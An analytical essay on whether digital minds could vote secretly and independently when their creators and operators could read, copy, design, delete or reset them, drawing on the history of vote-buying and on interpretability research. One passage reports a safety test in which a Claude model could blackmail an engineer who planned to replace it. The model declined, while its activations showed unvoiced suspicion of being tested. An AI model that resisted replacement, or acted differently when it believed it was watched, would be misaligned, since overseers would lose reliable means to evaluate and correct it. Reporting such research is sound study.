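# Ballot secrecy and voter independence when a mind's creator can inspect or design it

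## What a secret ballot protects and what a digital voter changes

In a secret ballot, nobody but the voter can learn how they voted. Almost every democracy uses secret ballots for parliamentary elections and referendums. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights calls for elections "by secret vote or by equivalent free voting procedures" (quoted in Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt, *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, 2022).

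The main purpose of a secret ballot is to stop patrons from directing votes. A patron is anyone who uses a voter's dependence on them to direct that person's vote, such as a landlord, an employer or a party with jobs to hand out. Elklit and Maley (2019), in *Why Ballot Secrecy Still Matters*, give the objectives as protecting the privacy of political beliefs, discouraging coercion and preventing vote-buying. All of these serve voter independence, which means that a vote expresses the voter's own judgement and not a patron's will.

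A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. If such a mind ever had a vote, the company running it might be able to read the vote as the mind made it, test the ballot on a copy beforehand, choose the mind's values before it existed, or switch it off for voting the wrong way. A curtained voting booth would not protect the mind from these powers, which no landlord had over a tenant.

No digital mind votes now, and current proposals give AI a smaller role. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes assistants that would advise people on candidates and ballot measures, and proxies that would vote the shares held by investment funds. In those schemes the vote still belongs to a person or an institution. Theories of who belongs in the electorate disagree about whether digital minds could qualify for a vote of their own. The question here is what it would take for their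 votes to be truly theirs if some did qualify.

### How the ballot works

The modern secret ballot began in 1856 in the Australian colony of Victoria, with ballot boxes and state-printed ballot papers. *Public Voting and Political Modernization* (Buchstein, 2010) reports that almost all democracies adopted this "Australian ballot" over the next 65 years.

Australia's referendum law still sets out the procedure in detail (Australian Government, 2025). The presiding officer first shows everyone present that the ballot box is empty, then fastens the lid. An official asks each voter for a name and address and whether they have already voted, marks the name off on a certified list, and hands over an initialled ballot paper. All the papers follow one official form, on a buff background, with a watermark or other approved feature to show that they are genuine. The voter goes alone into a compartment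 that screens them from view, writes "Yes" or "No", puts the paper in the box and leaves.

Nothing connects the record of who voted to the votes themselves. The initials on each paper are the official's. A paper with any mark that could identify the voter is void, even if the voter made the mark on purpose, because a bribed voter could otherwise use an agreed mark to signal to an agent watching the count. The papers mix inside the box, and after that, as the election reference site ACE Project explains, nobody can trace one back to a particular person. If a box holds only a few papers, officials may need to combine several boxes before they count.

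Ballot secrecy makes elections harder to run. Officials cannot look up a vote afterwards to check that they recorded it correctly, so they have to account for every ballot paper, and a voter who spoils one must hand it in before getting another. VotingWorks' *The Secret Ballot* even blames the secrecy requirement for everything that is hard about voting.

### Why secrecy is compulsory

Princeton CITP's *Erosion of the Secret Ballot*, a post from the university's technology policy centre, distinguishes weak secrecy from strong secrecy. Under weak secrecy, such as when voters can choose whether to use a booth, the ballot stays secret if the voter cooperates. Under strong secrecy, it stays secret even if the voter would like to reveal it. Modern election law aims at strong secrecy. Buchstein explains that secrecy is compulsory to stop people from "voluntarily" voting in the open.

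If a landlord lets it be known that loyal tenants will have no objection to voting where everyone can see, the tenants who comply show their votes, and those who insist on the booth reveal nearly as much. John Stuart Mill, who opposed the secret ballot, wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that where one person feels entitled to dictate another's vote, the superior will take silence or an evasive answer as proof of disobedience. A right to keep quiet is therefore not much use to a dependent voter. The tenant needs to be able to say "I voted your way" without the landlord being able to check.

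Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained the secret ballot in terms of bargaining. People normally gain from being able to prove what they have done, but voters are better off when a mandatory secret ballot takes that ability away. A threat works only if the person making it can tell whether the voter complied, and with a secret ballot both sides know that any punishment would bear no relation to the actual vote. Bribery fails for the same reason, since a buyer who cannot check the vote has little reason to pay. Election researchers use the term receipt-freeness to mean that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. Coercion resistance is a stronger condition, which requires that a voter can appear to obey a coercer while voting freely.

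Ballot secrecy does not forbid people to say how they voted. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* treats secrecy as a duty as well as a right, but the duty applies only inside the polling station, and anyone may disclose their vote outside. The code does allow penalties for publishing a photograph of the marked ballot paper, because a photograph, unlike a statement, is evidence of the vote. Technology has already weakened this distinction. Princeton CITP's *Voting, Secrecy, and Phonecams* observes that an employer could demand a video of the vote. An employee could perhaps fake the video, but few people would risk their job by doing so.

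### Digital minds and those who run them

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machine minds that have conscious experiences and desires and can reason and make their own decisions. Such a mind might come about in two broad ways. It could be an emulation, made by copying the working structure of a particular human brain, or an AI, built or trained without any one person as the original. The difference matters for voting because an emulation would start with the political opinions the copied person had formed over their life, while an AI would start with whatever its makers had given it.

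The creator is whoever chose a digital mind's starting values and abilities. For an AI, that would usually be the developer. An emulation's creator might choose only whose brain to scan and what, if anything, to edit afterwards, but that is still a good deal of choice. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses the word more broadly, for anyone who causes a particular instance of an AI to exist. The narrower sense is more useful for elections because it identifies who could have shaped the vote in advance.

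The operator is whoever controls the hardware the mind runs on. The creator and operator will often be the same company, but a developer might sell a mind to a firm that had no part in forming its values and would then have complete control over whether it runs.

A saved state is a stored snapshot of a digital mind from which an operator can restart or copy the mind. Saved states would protect a mind against hardware failure, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AIs so that a later society could compensate them for restrictions imposed for safety. But an operator can also use a saved state to return a mind to how it was at an earlier time, such as a month ago.

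### Four assumptions and the powers that break them

The polling booth protects a voter only if four conditions hold: no one can observe the choice, no one can prove it afterwards, the voter's preferences existed before the patron took an interest in them, and the voter survives whatever the vote. Lawmakers have had little reason to spell out the last two, because no patron has ever been able to manufacture an adult voter or restore one from a backup.

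Reading a digital voter's mind breaks the assumption that nobody can observe the choice. A screen is enough for human voters because they deliberate inside their skulls, and others could see only the marking of the ballot. A digital mind deliberates in memory that the operator controls. The operator could access that data unless something kept it out, though whether it could interpret the data is a technical question whose answer may differ between an emulation and an AI. Present law has one faint parallel in the Australian Government's referendum rules, which let a voter who cannot see, read or physically mark the paper choose a helper to take into the compartment. A digital voter would have its operator present every time, without having chosen it. It would also lose the tenant's last resort of lying to the landlord about the vote, because the operator could look up the truth.

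Rehearsing a voter means running a copy of them through the choice before the election. This breaks the assumption that nobody can prove afterwards how someone voted. Statistical prediction has already weakened that assumption for humans. Mainz and colleagues cite a model that predicted people's choices in the 2016 US presidential election from their public Facebook profiles with 82.5 per cent accuracy, and they argue that a vengeful employer or neighbour does not need certainty to act. They concede that such predictions don't help a vote-buyer, because a person who fits the profile can always vote the other way.

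A copy of a digital voter is much better evidence of how it will vote than a profile. The copy has the voter's own memories and habits of thought, and it will give the same answer as the original if both receive the same information and the software behaves the same way each time. A conversation shortly before the vote or a random step in the computation could still make their answers differ, so questioning a copy doesn't prove how the original votes. But it may be good enough evidence for someone to pay or punish the voter. A digital voter that wanted to sell its vote could also give the buyer a copy to question.

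A creator could also secure votes through design, by building a mind that sincerely favours the creator's side. A landlord has to take the tenants' opinions as they are and work against them with money or fear, and the secret ballot makes both unreliable. The creator would not need to threaten the designed voter or find out how it voted, because it would vote the creator's way even in perfect secrecy. Parents, schools and newspapers also shape human preferences, but slowly and in competition with one another, and none of them can specify the result. Secrecy cannot limit a creator's power to design preferences, even in principle, which is why Bostrom and Shulman warn that minds mass-produced to support a cause would force a change either in one-person-one-vote or in the rules for making minds.

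Deleting or resetting a digital voter breaks the assumption that the voter survives. An evicted tenant has suffered a serious harm but can still complain, sue and vote again, whereas a deleted mind can do none of this. The operator might also lose very little by carrying out a threat of deletion because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a copy of the newest edition can replace the deleted mind immediately. An employer who sacks a good worker over politics has to find another one. If the operator instead resets the voter to a state saved before the campaign, whatever had changed its mind since then is gone, and the restored voter may not know that it has lost anything.

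People who write about emulations have noticed most of these dangers, though they were usually concerned with welfare rather than elections. The technology site Gizmodo, reporting on the ethicist Anders Sandberg's work, listed copying, editing, instant erasure and a lack of privacy among the problems an emulation could face. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) treats vulnerability as a likely feature of conscious emulations and a neglected issue in the ethics of creating them.

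### A town with a thousand digital voters

An invented example helps quantify these powers. A town has 9,000 human voters and 1,000 digital voters, and one firm operates all the digital ones. The town holds a referendum on a proposal the firm supports. If everyone votes freely, the result is as follows.

| Voters | For the firm's side | Against |
|---|---:|---:|
| 9,000 humans | 4,550 | 4,450 |
| 1,000 digital minds | 400 | 600 |
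| Total | 4,950 | 5,050 |

The firm loses by 100 votes. Converting one opponent moves the margin by two, because the firm gains a vote and the other side loses one. Fifty conversions produce a tie at 5,000 each, and 51 give the firm a win by 5,001 to 4,999. Keeping an opponent from voting moves the margin by only one, so the firm would have to keep 101 opponents from voting to win by 4,950 to 4,949. If it converts *c* opponents and keeps *r* others from voting, it wins whenever 2*c* + *r* is greater than 100. For example, 30 conversions and 41 absences would be enough.

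These are small numbers for an operator. Fifty-one voters are about half of one per cent of the electorate and 8.5 per cent of the digital minds that oppose the firm. The operator could convert them with a design choice or a well-timed reset. It could remove 101 voters by deleting them, or by suspending them only until the polls closed.

The number of digital voters the firm must delete to win depends on whether it knows who its opponents are. With a list of them, obtained by reading or rehearsal, it can win by deleting 101. Without a list, it would have to delete digital voters at random. Since 40 in every 100 would be its own supporters, each 100 deletions would improve its margin by only 20 votes on average, and it would need a little over 500 to expect a win. When votes are secret, the firm must therefore delete about five times as many voters, which is a real but limited protection.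 The human voters alone favour the firm by 4,550 to 4,450, so if all 1,000 digital minds were offline on polling day, it would win by 100 votes without learning how any of them meant to vote.

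## How patrons have controlled votes and what secrecy changed

Landlords, employers and party machines have long controlled other people's votes. In most known cases, the patron controlled something the voter depended on and had a way to find out how the voter had voted. The secret ballot takes away the patron's way of finding out, but leaves the voter just as dependent.

### When a threat works

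Suppose a landlord threatens to evict any tenant who votes the wrong way. Call the loss the tenant would suffer *L*, and the cost to the tenant of voting against their own view *c*. The tenant has some chance *d*₁ of eviction after disobeying and some chance *d*₀ after obeying, which is not zero because landlords make mistakes and also evict people for other reasons. Disobeying has an expected cost of *d*₁*L*, while obeying has an expected cost of *d*₀*L* plus *c*. The tenant therefore does better to obey when

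(*d*₁ − *d*₀)*L* > *c*

Suppose eviction would cost a tenant $5,000 and voting freely is worth $200 to them. With open voting, the landlord evicts 60 per cent of those who disobey and 5 per cent of those who obey. The left side is then 0.55 × $5,000, or $2,750, which is more than $200, so the tenant obeys. With a secret ballot, the landlord cannot tell the two groups apart, so *d*₁ equals *d*₀ and the left side is zero however much the tenant stands to lose. An angry landlord might still evict 30 per cent of all tenants after losing the election, which would hurt the tenants badly but give none of them a reason to obey.

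Imperfect secrecy may be enough to protect this tenant. The threat works only if disobeying raises the chance of eviction by more than 4 percentage points, since 4 per cent of $5,000 is $200. For someone with $50,000 to lose, the threshold would be only 0.4 percentage points. The more a voter depends on a patron, the better the secrecy has to be, and a mind that needs its operator for every hour of running time would be more dependent than any tenant is on a landlord.

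The same inequality applies to bribes if *L* is a reward the voter would lose by disobeying. In both cases, the relevant probabilities are the voter's own estimates.

### Chile before and after 1958

The most detailed evidence that a secret ballot can end a patron's control over votes comes from rural Chile. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2006) compared elections before and after Chile introduced an official secret ballot in 1958. They focused on the *inquilinos*, workers who lived on a landowner's estate under long-term arrangements that often passed from parent to child.

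Most inquilino families probably thought life on the estate was better than the alternatives, which were migrant labour or the nitrate fields in the northern desert. Baland and Robinson explain why this gave landowners political power. A landowner sees the harvest but not how hard each person worked, so it is profitable to offer more than workers could earn elsewhere and to sack them when output is poor. The landowner pays this premium to get the work done, but can also threaten to take it away to control how workers vote. In their model, the landowner gains by dictating the vote whenever the premium, added up over the years the job is likely to last, is worth more to the worker than voting for their own party. This is the obedience condition again, with the value of the job as *L*.

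The model also explains why parties dealt with landowners instead of approaching rural voters one by one. A self-employed farmer wants compensation for voting against the party they prefer. A landowner can sell a worker's vote without compensating the worker, because the worker already fears losing the job.

Chilean landowners usually registered their workers to vote, teaching them to sign their names because the law required voters to be literate. On election day the landowners went to the polls with them. Until 1958 each party printed its own ballot papers. Voters had to ask for the paper of the party they wanted, which revealed their choice, and many landowners handed out the papers themselves. A law of 31 May 1958 replaced these papers with a single official ballot that listed every party.

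Baland and Robinson collected election results for 246 of Chile's 295 communes, the smallest administrative units, and combined them with agricultural censuses. They expected that before the reform, the right-wing parties, which the landed families traditionally supported, did best where inquilinos made up more of the electorate, and that they lost this advantage afterwards. The table divides the communes at the median number of inquilinos per registered voter.

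| Communes | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 |
| More inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 |
| Gap in points | 17.0 | 2.9 | −14.1 |

The right lost votes everywhere, so secrecy can't explain the whole decline. The relevant figure is the extra 14.1 points it lost where inquilinos were numerous. In the main regression, which compares each commune with itself over time, 10 more inquilinos per 100 voters was associated with a right-wing vote share 4.4 points higher in 1957. By 1965 this association had almost disappeared. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2008), the published version of the study, reports the same result.

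One weakness is that nobody recorded how many of the voters added between the two elections were inquilinos. Baland and Robinson repeated the analysis under six different assumptions about registration. Most gave similar results, but under one assumption, which they consider implausible, the fall after the reform is too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was also smaller in the 1961 election than in 1965. People may have needed time to trust the new ballot, or other changes in the countryside may also have contributed.

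If owning an estate meant controlling votes, buyers should have paid extra for that control, and land prices should have dropped when it ended. Baland and Robinson (2012), in *The Political Value of Land*, found that prices fell by about 26 per cent in areas where ties between landowners and inquilinos were predominant.

*The Political Value of Land*, an earlier working paper by Baland and Robinson (2011), shows where such a figure comes from. It uses 1,117 newspaper advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares, published between August 1956 and December 1960. Adjusted for inflation, the average asking price fell from 171,000 pesos per hectare before the reform to 109,000 after it, and it fell most in provinces with many inquilinos. The final sale prices may have been different.

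Baland and Robinson argue against the alternative explanation that landowners expected a left-wing government to take their land. They point out that a Conservative won the presidency in 1958, that share prices rose afterwards, and that the state could not expropriate a farm for its size alone until 1967. They are less confident in ruling out the effect of lower inflation after 1958, which may have made land less attractive as a place to keep money.

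They also checked whether votes could have been worth so much, using the prices that parties paid for votes in Chilean cities around 1915. On a typical large estate, the inquilinos' votes alone would have been worth between 3.7 and 13.2 per cent of the farm's value, well short of a quarter. Doubling this to allow for the inquilinos' families gives 7.4 to 26.4 per cent. Counting every employee on the estate, but no families, gives 10.1 to 41 per cent. The estimate is therefore believable if landowners controlled more than the inquilinos' own votes or received other political favours in return.

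### Britain and the United States

British landlords had similar power before the Ballot Act of 1872. In 1841 Lord Stanley said that people forecast county elections by counting the great landowners and the tenants under each of them. The statistical evidence on what the Act changed is much thinner than for Chile. Aidt and Jensen (2015), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, compared turnout in 1868 and 1874 in 65 single-member constituencies. They expected turnout to fall once nobody could reliably buy votes. They estimated a fall, but it was not statistically significant, and with only one election before the reform and one after, they could not separate the effect of the secret ballot from that of anything else that changed in those six years.

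In the United States, parties printed their own tickets, often on coloured paper. A party worker could give a voter a ticket, follow them to the ballot box and pay them afterwards. Aidt and Jensen cite an 1892 estimate that 16 per cent of Connecticut's voters were for sale, at prices from $2 to $20. The states replaced party tickets with the official Australian ballot one at a time, from Massachusetts in 1888 to South Carolina in 1950, so researchers can compare early and late adopters.

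Turnout fell when the secret ballot was introduced. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, attributes a drop of 7 percentage points to secrecy after allowing for other changes in election law. Aidt and Jensen, who extended Heckelman's analysis to elections for governor in 48 states between 1870 and 1950, estimate a drop of 5.6 points. Heckelman argues that payments had been a main reason for voting, and that many people stopped voting once the parties stopped paying them.

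Other researchers explain the same drop differently. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* attributes more of it to ballot design, because turnout fell significantly in states that chose an "office bloc" layout, which groups candidates by office instead of by party. Guenther, in *Voting Alone*, found a steep fall even where parties had no reason to buy votes, and suggests that people had been voting partly because friends and neighbours were watching. Secrecy can also raise turnout by protecting people who were afraid to vote. Aidt and Jensen mention Imperial Germany, where employers and officials had intimidated voters and turnout rose after the reform. A change in turnout alone is therefore poor evidence of how much control patrons had lost. The Chilean study is more convincing because it looks at which parties people voted for.

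Aidt and Jensen also found that places tended to adopt the secret ballot as they became richer. In their sample of Western European countries, the United States, Canada and New Zealand, an average country had a 0.3 per cent chance of reform in any year, and one with income per head one standard deviation higher had a 2.6 per cent chance. They argue that prosperity had already made votes more expensive and voters less dependent, so patrons had less to lose from reform. If so, a simple comparison of elections before and after the secret ballot may attribute some effects of higher incomes to secrecy. Secrecy would also often have come to voters who had already gained some independence, whereas a society might have to give it to digital voters who had none.

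### Paying people to stay home or to turn out

A secret ballot hides how people vote, but officials still record who voted, and patrons can use that record. Cox and Kousser's *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981) examined turnout and newspaper reports in New York State from 1870 to 1916 and found that party workers paid more people to stay at home after the secret ballot arrived. A Democratic state chairman explained that the new law kept parties from seeing how a man voted, but they could still see whether a man they had paid not to vote had stayed at home.

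Parties can also pay their own supporters to vote. Nichter (2008), in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, argues that many payments that look like vote-buying are of this kind. A party that pays a supporter who might otherwise stay home only has to check that they went to the polls, because it already knows which side they prefer. The party therefore needs to know people's opinions in advance, which an operator might learn very easily.

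Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2014), in *Varieties of Clientelism*, describe a party with a single $100 budget for four kinds of payment and 12 people to spend it on, each with their own price. The party can pay an opponent to switch, a supporter to turn out, an opponent to stay home, or a non-voting opponent to turn out and vote for it. As in the town referendum, a switched vote counts twice as much as any of the others. The cheapest mix of all four gains the party eight votes.

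If nobody could check how anyone voted, the party could still pay supporters to turn out and opponents to stay home. With the same 12 people and the same prices, it would gain four votes for $70, half as many as it would gain without secrecy. The remaining $30 would not be enough for a fifth.

Real parties seem to divide their efforts this way. Before the 2017 election for governor in the State of Mexico, a strategy document attributed to the governing party appeared online. It listed some precincts where the party should get people to vote and others where it should keep them from voting. The plan for raising turnout probably involved paying voters. Turnout in the precincts assigned to that plan was 9.8 percentage points higher than in comparable ones. Across all the precincts the document targeted, turnout showed no clear change, since some of the tactics worked in opposite directions.

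Compulsory voting leaves a patron little room to buy turnout or absence, but Gans-Morse and colleagues predict that it would shift patrons' spending towards buying votes, because more people with weak opinions would turn up and their votes are cheap. In a survey across the Americas, 10.9 per cent of people in countries with compulsory voting said that parties sometimes or often offered them benefits for their votes, against 5.3 per cent where voting was optional. The two groups of countries differ in many other ways, so an experiment in Peru is better evidence. The government had cut the fine for not voting from about $50 to as little as $6 in the poorest districts, but had hardly publicised the change. Telling randomly chosen people about the lower fines reduced both turnout and vote-buying. Compulsory voting is therefore safest where the ballot is properly secret.

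### Getting around the booth

The obedience condition depends on what a patron can find out in practice, even where the law makes the ballot secret. France had a nominally secret ballot before 1913, but the ballot papers differed subtly in thickness, colour and size. Baland and Robinson describe how election officials used these differences to work out how people had voted and told local notables, who were often the voters' landlords or employers. In the German countryside, candidates and their agents supplied the ballots, and a poor man might be physically unable to get one for anyone but the squire's candidate.

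More recent methods are just as simple. Gans-Morse and colleagues mention parties in the Philippines that gave voters carbon paper to copy their ballots, and Italian parties that lent them camera phones to photograph theirs. Parties also use local agents, or brokers, who know the voters and can often guess how they voted from what they say and who their friends are. Susan Stokes, a political scientist who studied vote-buying in Argentina, argued that usually only one party in a community has the network and the money to do this. The voter then has no rival patron to turn to.

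None of these methods gives certainty, but the tenant with $5,000 to lose will obey if a broker's guesses raise the chance of punishment by as little as 5 percentage points. A patron who guesses badly will punish some people who obeyed, which raises *d*₀ and weakens the threat. Patrons therefore have a practical reason to want better information.

Employers can get around ballot secrecy by controlling what workers do in public. Baland and Robinson point out that someone who fears for their job may stay away from demonstrations, unions and political campaigns even when the ballot is perfectly secret. They can vote freely, but they may have heard only the employer's side, and they have no safe way to organise with others who disagree.

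### Voters who doubt that the ballot is secret

A tenant who wrongly believes that the landlord can see their vote will act as if it were true. In *Vote buying, beliefs, and the secret ballot*, Justesen, Bøttkjær and colleagues use a model of voters' beliefs to explain why parties keep buying votes even though the law lets people vote as they please. A patron may not need to monitor anyone if enough voters believe they are being monitored.

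Such doubts exist even in long-established democracies. In 2010, researchers working with Connecticut's Secretary of State sent registered voters letters about ballot secrecy. Turnout rose by about 3.4 percentage points among people who had never voted, and did not seem to change among those who had. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2014), in *Ballot secrecy concerns and voter mobilization*, report that a private group's letter before Wisconsin's 2012 recall election had a smaller effect, about one point. A similar letter in Mississippi in 2014 had no effect on turnout.

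The differences may come from who sent the letter, how much interest the election drew, or how unlikely the recipients already were to vote. The experiments measured turnout, so they can't show whether reassured people voted differently. They suggest that some people don't vote because they don't trust the ballot, and that an official explanation can persuade a few of them to vote.

A digital voter would find it harder to believe assurances that its vote was secret. A person can look around a voting compartment and see that nobody is watching, but a mind running on somebody else's hardware could not easily check who was reading its memory. An operator unable to interpret that memory could still hint that it was able to.

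### What bans on vote-buying forbid

Secrecy leaves many ways to pay for political behaviour, so the law usually forbids the payment as well. In elections to federal office, United States law makes it a crime to offer or accept payment for voting, withholding a vote, or voting for or against a candidate. This covers payments for turnout and absence, which a secret ballot cannot prevent. In 2004, five Democratic Party workers in East St. Louis offered poor residents cigarettes, beer, medicine or $5 to $10 to go to the polls, and all five were convicted.

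Chile's 1958 reform also banned vote-buying. Earlier in the century, city politicians had bought votes so openly that some candidates advertised in print that they would pay more than their rivals. Many voters believed that the government supplied the money and that a politician who didn't pay had stolen it.

One argument for banning vote buying is political equality. In Aidt and Jensen's model, a free market in votes would favour the rich. Voters will sell for a sum that makes up for getting a policy they like less, and since an extra dollar matters more to a poor person, the poor will sell for less. A wealthy buyer could then collect the votes of the people who most need political influence.

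Another argument is that vote sellers impose costs on everyone else. In a town of 10,000 voters, a firm might want a permit that would cost each voter $50. Each voter knows that a single vote will almost certainly not decide the matter, so $5 may be enough to buy it. The firm can get a majority of 5,001 votes for $25,005, and the town loses $500,000. Every seller made a reasonable choice, but nearly all are worse off than if nobody had been allowed to sell.

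Opponents of a ban on vote buying argue that the sellers are adults who would rather have the money, and that the law takes a source of income from people who have few others. A market would also let people who care little about an issue sell their votes to people who care a great deal. Politicians already promise tax cuts and benefits to the groups whose support they want, which opponents see as buying votes with public money.

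A promised tax cut differs from a payment for a vote because it goes to everyone who qualifies, including people who voted against it, so it gives nobody a personal reason to obey. It is also public, so rivals can attack it or offer something better. The argument from consent has some force when the seller is independent of the buyer, but much less when the buyer is also the seller's landlord or employer. A worker who refuses the money may lose the job, and to an outsider the threat would look like an ordinary sale.

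Payments for turnout are harder to judge. Gans-Morse and colleagues cite the legal scholar Richard Hasen, who argues that such payments may make participation more equal by bringing poor people to the polls. The argument is strongest if the money comes from a neutral source and goes to anyone who votes. A party that pays only its own supporters raises turnout only among the poor voters who already favor it.

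A ban also works only if somebody finds out about the payment. Buyer and seller both have reasons to keep quiet, and a worker who depends on the buyer has more to lose by reporting it. In Brazil, more than a million people signed a petition in 1999 for stricter laws against vote buying, and prosecutors later brought cases against nearly 700 politicians. All of these laws assume that the voter exists before the bribe, and none mentions a patron who creates a voter instead of bribing one.

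## Keeping the operator from reading the vote in the voter's mind

Chilean landowners lost much of their control over workers' votes once they could no longer see which party's ballot paper a worker asked for. The operator of a digital voter might not need to see a ballot paper, because it could look for the vote in the voter's memory.

Some ways of reading a digital mind's vote would take no special skill. When the mind marks a ballot, the operator can record the signal as it passes through the operator's machine. If the mind reasons in written words before it answers, as many current AI models do, the operator can read those words. Encrypting the ballot doesn't help if the encryption happens in memory that the operator controls, because the operator can copy the vote first. Reading a view that the mind has never expressed is harder, and the best evidence on whether it is possible comes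 from current AI models.

### Finding political views inside a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as they pass through the model's layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers run the model on many examples with known labels, record the activations, and find the weighted sum that best predicts the labels. They then test the probe on examples not used in training.

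Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for positions on the American liberal–conservative scale. They prompted three small models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress). They labeled each politician with a standard score, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), that political scientists calculate from lawmakers' voting records.

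Each model has many attention heads (1,024 in Llama-2-7b-chat), which combine information from different parts of the text. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each head using half the politicians and tested it on the other half. On a scale where 1 means the probe ranks the politicians perfectly, the best probe in each model scored about 0.85. When they shuffled the labels at random, the score was about 0.15.

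The models might simply have memorised each politician's score, so the researchers also tested the same probes, without retraining, on news outlets. They prompted the models to write as each of 400 outlets and compared the probes' predictions with published ratings of the outlets' political slant. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.80, so the probes seem to measure position on a general political scale.

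This does not yet amount to reading a vote. The probes recovered the political position of a politician or newspaper that the model was imitating, and a model can imitate a conservative senator without preferring conservative policies. In a follow-up study, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang writes that it is unclear how these representations contribute to a model's decisions.

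Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found that a model can contain more political information than its answers show. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B. When prompted for the author's party, the model answered correctly 64.4 per cent of the time. A probe on its activations separated the parties much better. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, it would rank them correctly about 94.5 per cent of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets contain nothing partisan, which lowers the first figure more than the second. The probe recovered the tweet author's party, not the model's own view.

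The closest existing work to reading a vote concerns a model's own choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of tasks and let them choose which to do. They used these choices to calculate how strongly each model favoured each task, then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict those preferences from the model's activations. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.87 for one model and 0.94 for the other. The correlation stayed above 0.8 when the researchers left an entire topic out of the training. An operator could try the same method on a digital voter, by having it choose between hundreds of policies and then predicting its view of one it had never discussed.

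The probe was less reliable when Gilg and colleagues prompted one of the models to play an "evil" persona, and the correlation fell to 0.24. This was still better than assuming that the persona shared the model's usual preferences, because the two sets of preferences were slightly negatively correlated.

An ordinary conversation can also mislead a probe. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate factual answers from false ones. They replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. On questions about the subject of the conversation, the probes classified factual answers as false and vice versa. Their results on general science questions stayed roughly the same.

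If political views behave the same way, an operator that trained its probe before a campaign might misread the voters the campaign had engaged most and punish its own supporters. But this is a weak protection, because the operator could train a new probe whenever it had fresh examples.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that produces descriptions in ordinary language. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

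The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used this method on the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and that it could blackmail him. It did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions showed such a suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced it. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but signs of suspicion tended to become less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions tracked something real.

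These descriptions also contain many invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the versions that Anthropic released for four open models. Another AI system, given only the descriptions, answered classification questions about the original text correctly 79 to 86 per cent of the time. Yet the text did not support, or contradicted, between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions. For example, one text gave a musician's real name, but the description gave several wrong ones.

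Both results are possible because the descriptions tend to get the subject right and the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general claims were more accurate than specific ones, and that claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. This should worry the designer of a secret ballot, because in a referendum the operator needs only one general fact, whether the voter favours Yes or No, and the voter may think about it many times.

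A digital voter might fail to hide its view from its operator. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Descriptions of the models' activations included the word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions examined. At the lower rate, someone who read the descriptions at 20 independent positions would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the word at least once. Real positions are not independent, however, and some of the information may have come from the hints in the models' replies. The system that produced the descriptions had been trained on each model's original version and worked on the altered copies without retraining, so an operator with a thousand voters built on one model might need only one such system.

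### How accurate the operator has to be

An operator could use a method of reading votes even if it had a high error rate. In the town with 1,000 digital voters, 400 support the operating firm's side and 600 oppose it. If the method were equally accurate for both groups, the firm could threaten to punish every voter flagged as having disobeyed. Or it could secretly delete voters flagged as opponents until it expected to win.

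| Accuracy of the method | Extra risk of punishment for disobeying | Expected deletions needed to win |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 points | 505 |
| 60% | 20 points | 263 |
| 70% | 40 points | 182 |
| 80% | 60 points | 142 |
| 90% | 80 points | 118 |
| 100% | 100 points | 101 |

The tenant with $5,000 to lose obeyed if disobedience raised the risk of punishment by more than 4 percentage points. A method of detecting votes that was right just over 52 per cent of the time would raise the risk by that much. For a voter with $50,000 to lose, just over 50.2 per cent would be enough. Deletion needs better information to be efficient, but at 80 per cent accuracy the firm needs only about 40 more deletions than it would with a perfect list.

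The firm's threat works only if the firm can learn what each voter chose. If it punished voters for opinions they held before the vote, they would suffer however they voted and have no reason to vote differently. To delete its opponents, the firm needs to know only their opinions. A safeguard that hides votes but leaves opinions readable would therefore stop the threat but not the deletions.

### What would carry over to emulations

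All of these results come from language models, and no human emulation exists to test. Unlike a neuroscientist, an emulation's operator could record the activity of every simulated neuron, without noise, as often as it liked. Training a probe requires only numbers and labels, so the basic method should carry over. The recordings would supply the numbers, and the operator could get the labels by asking the emulation questions.

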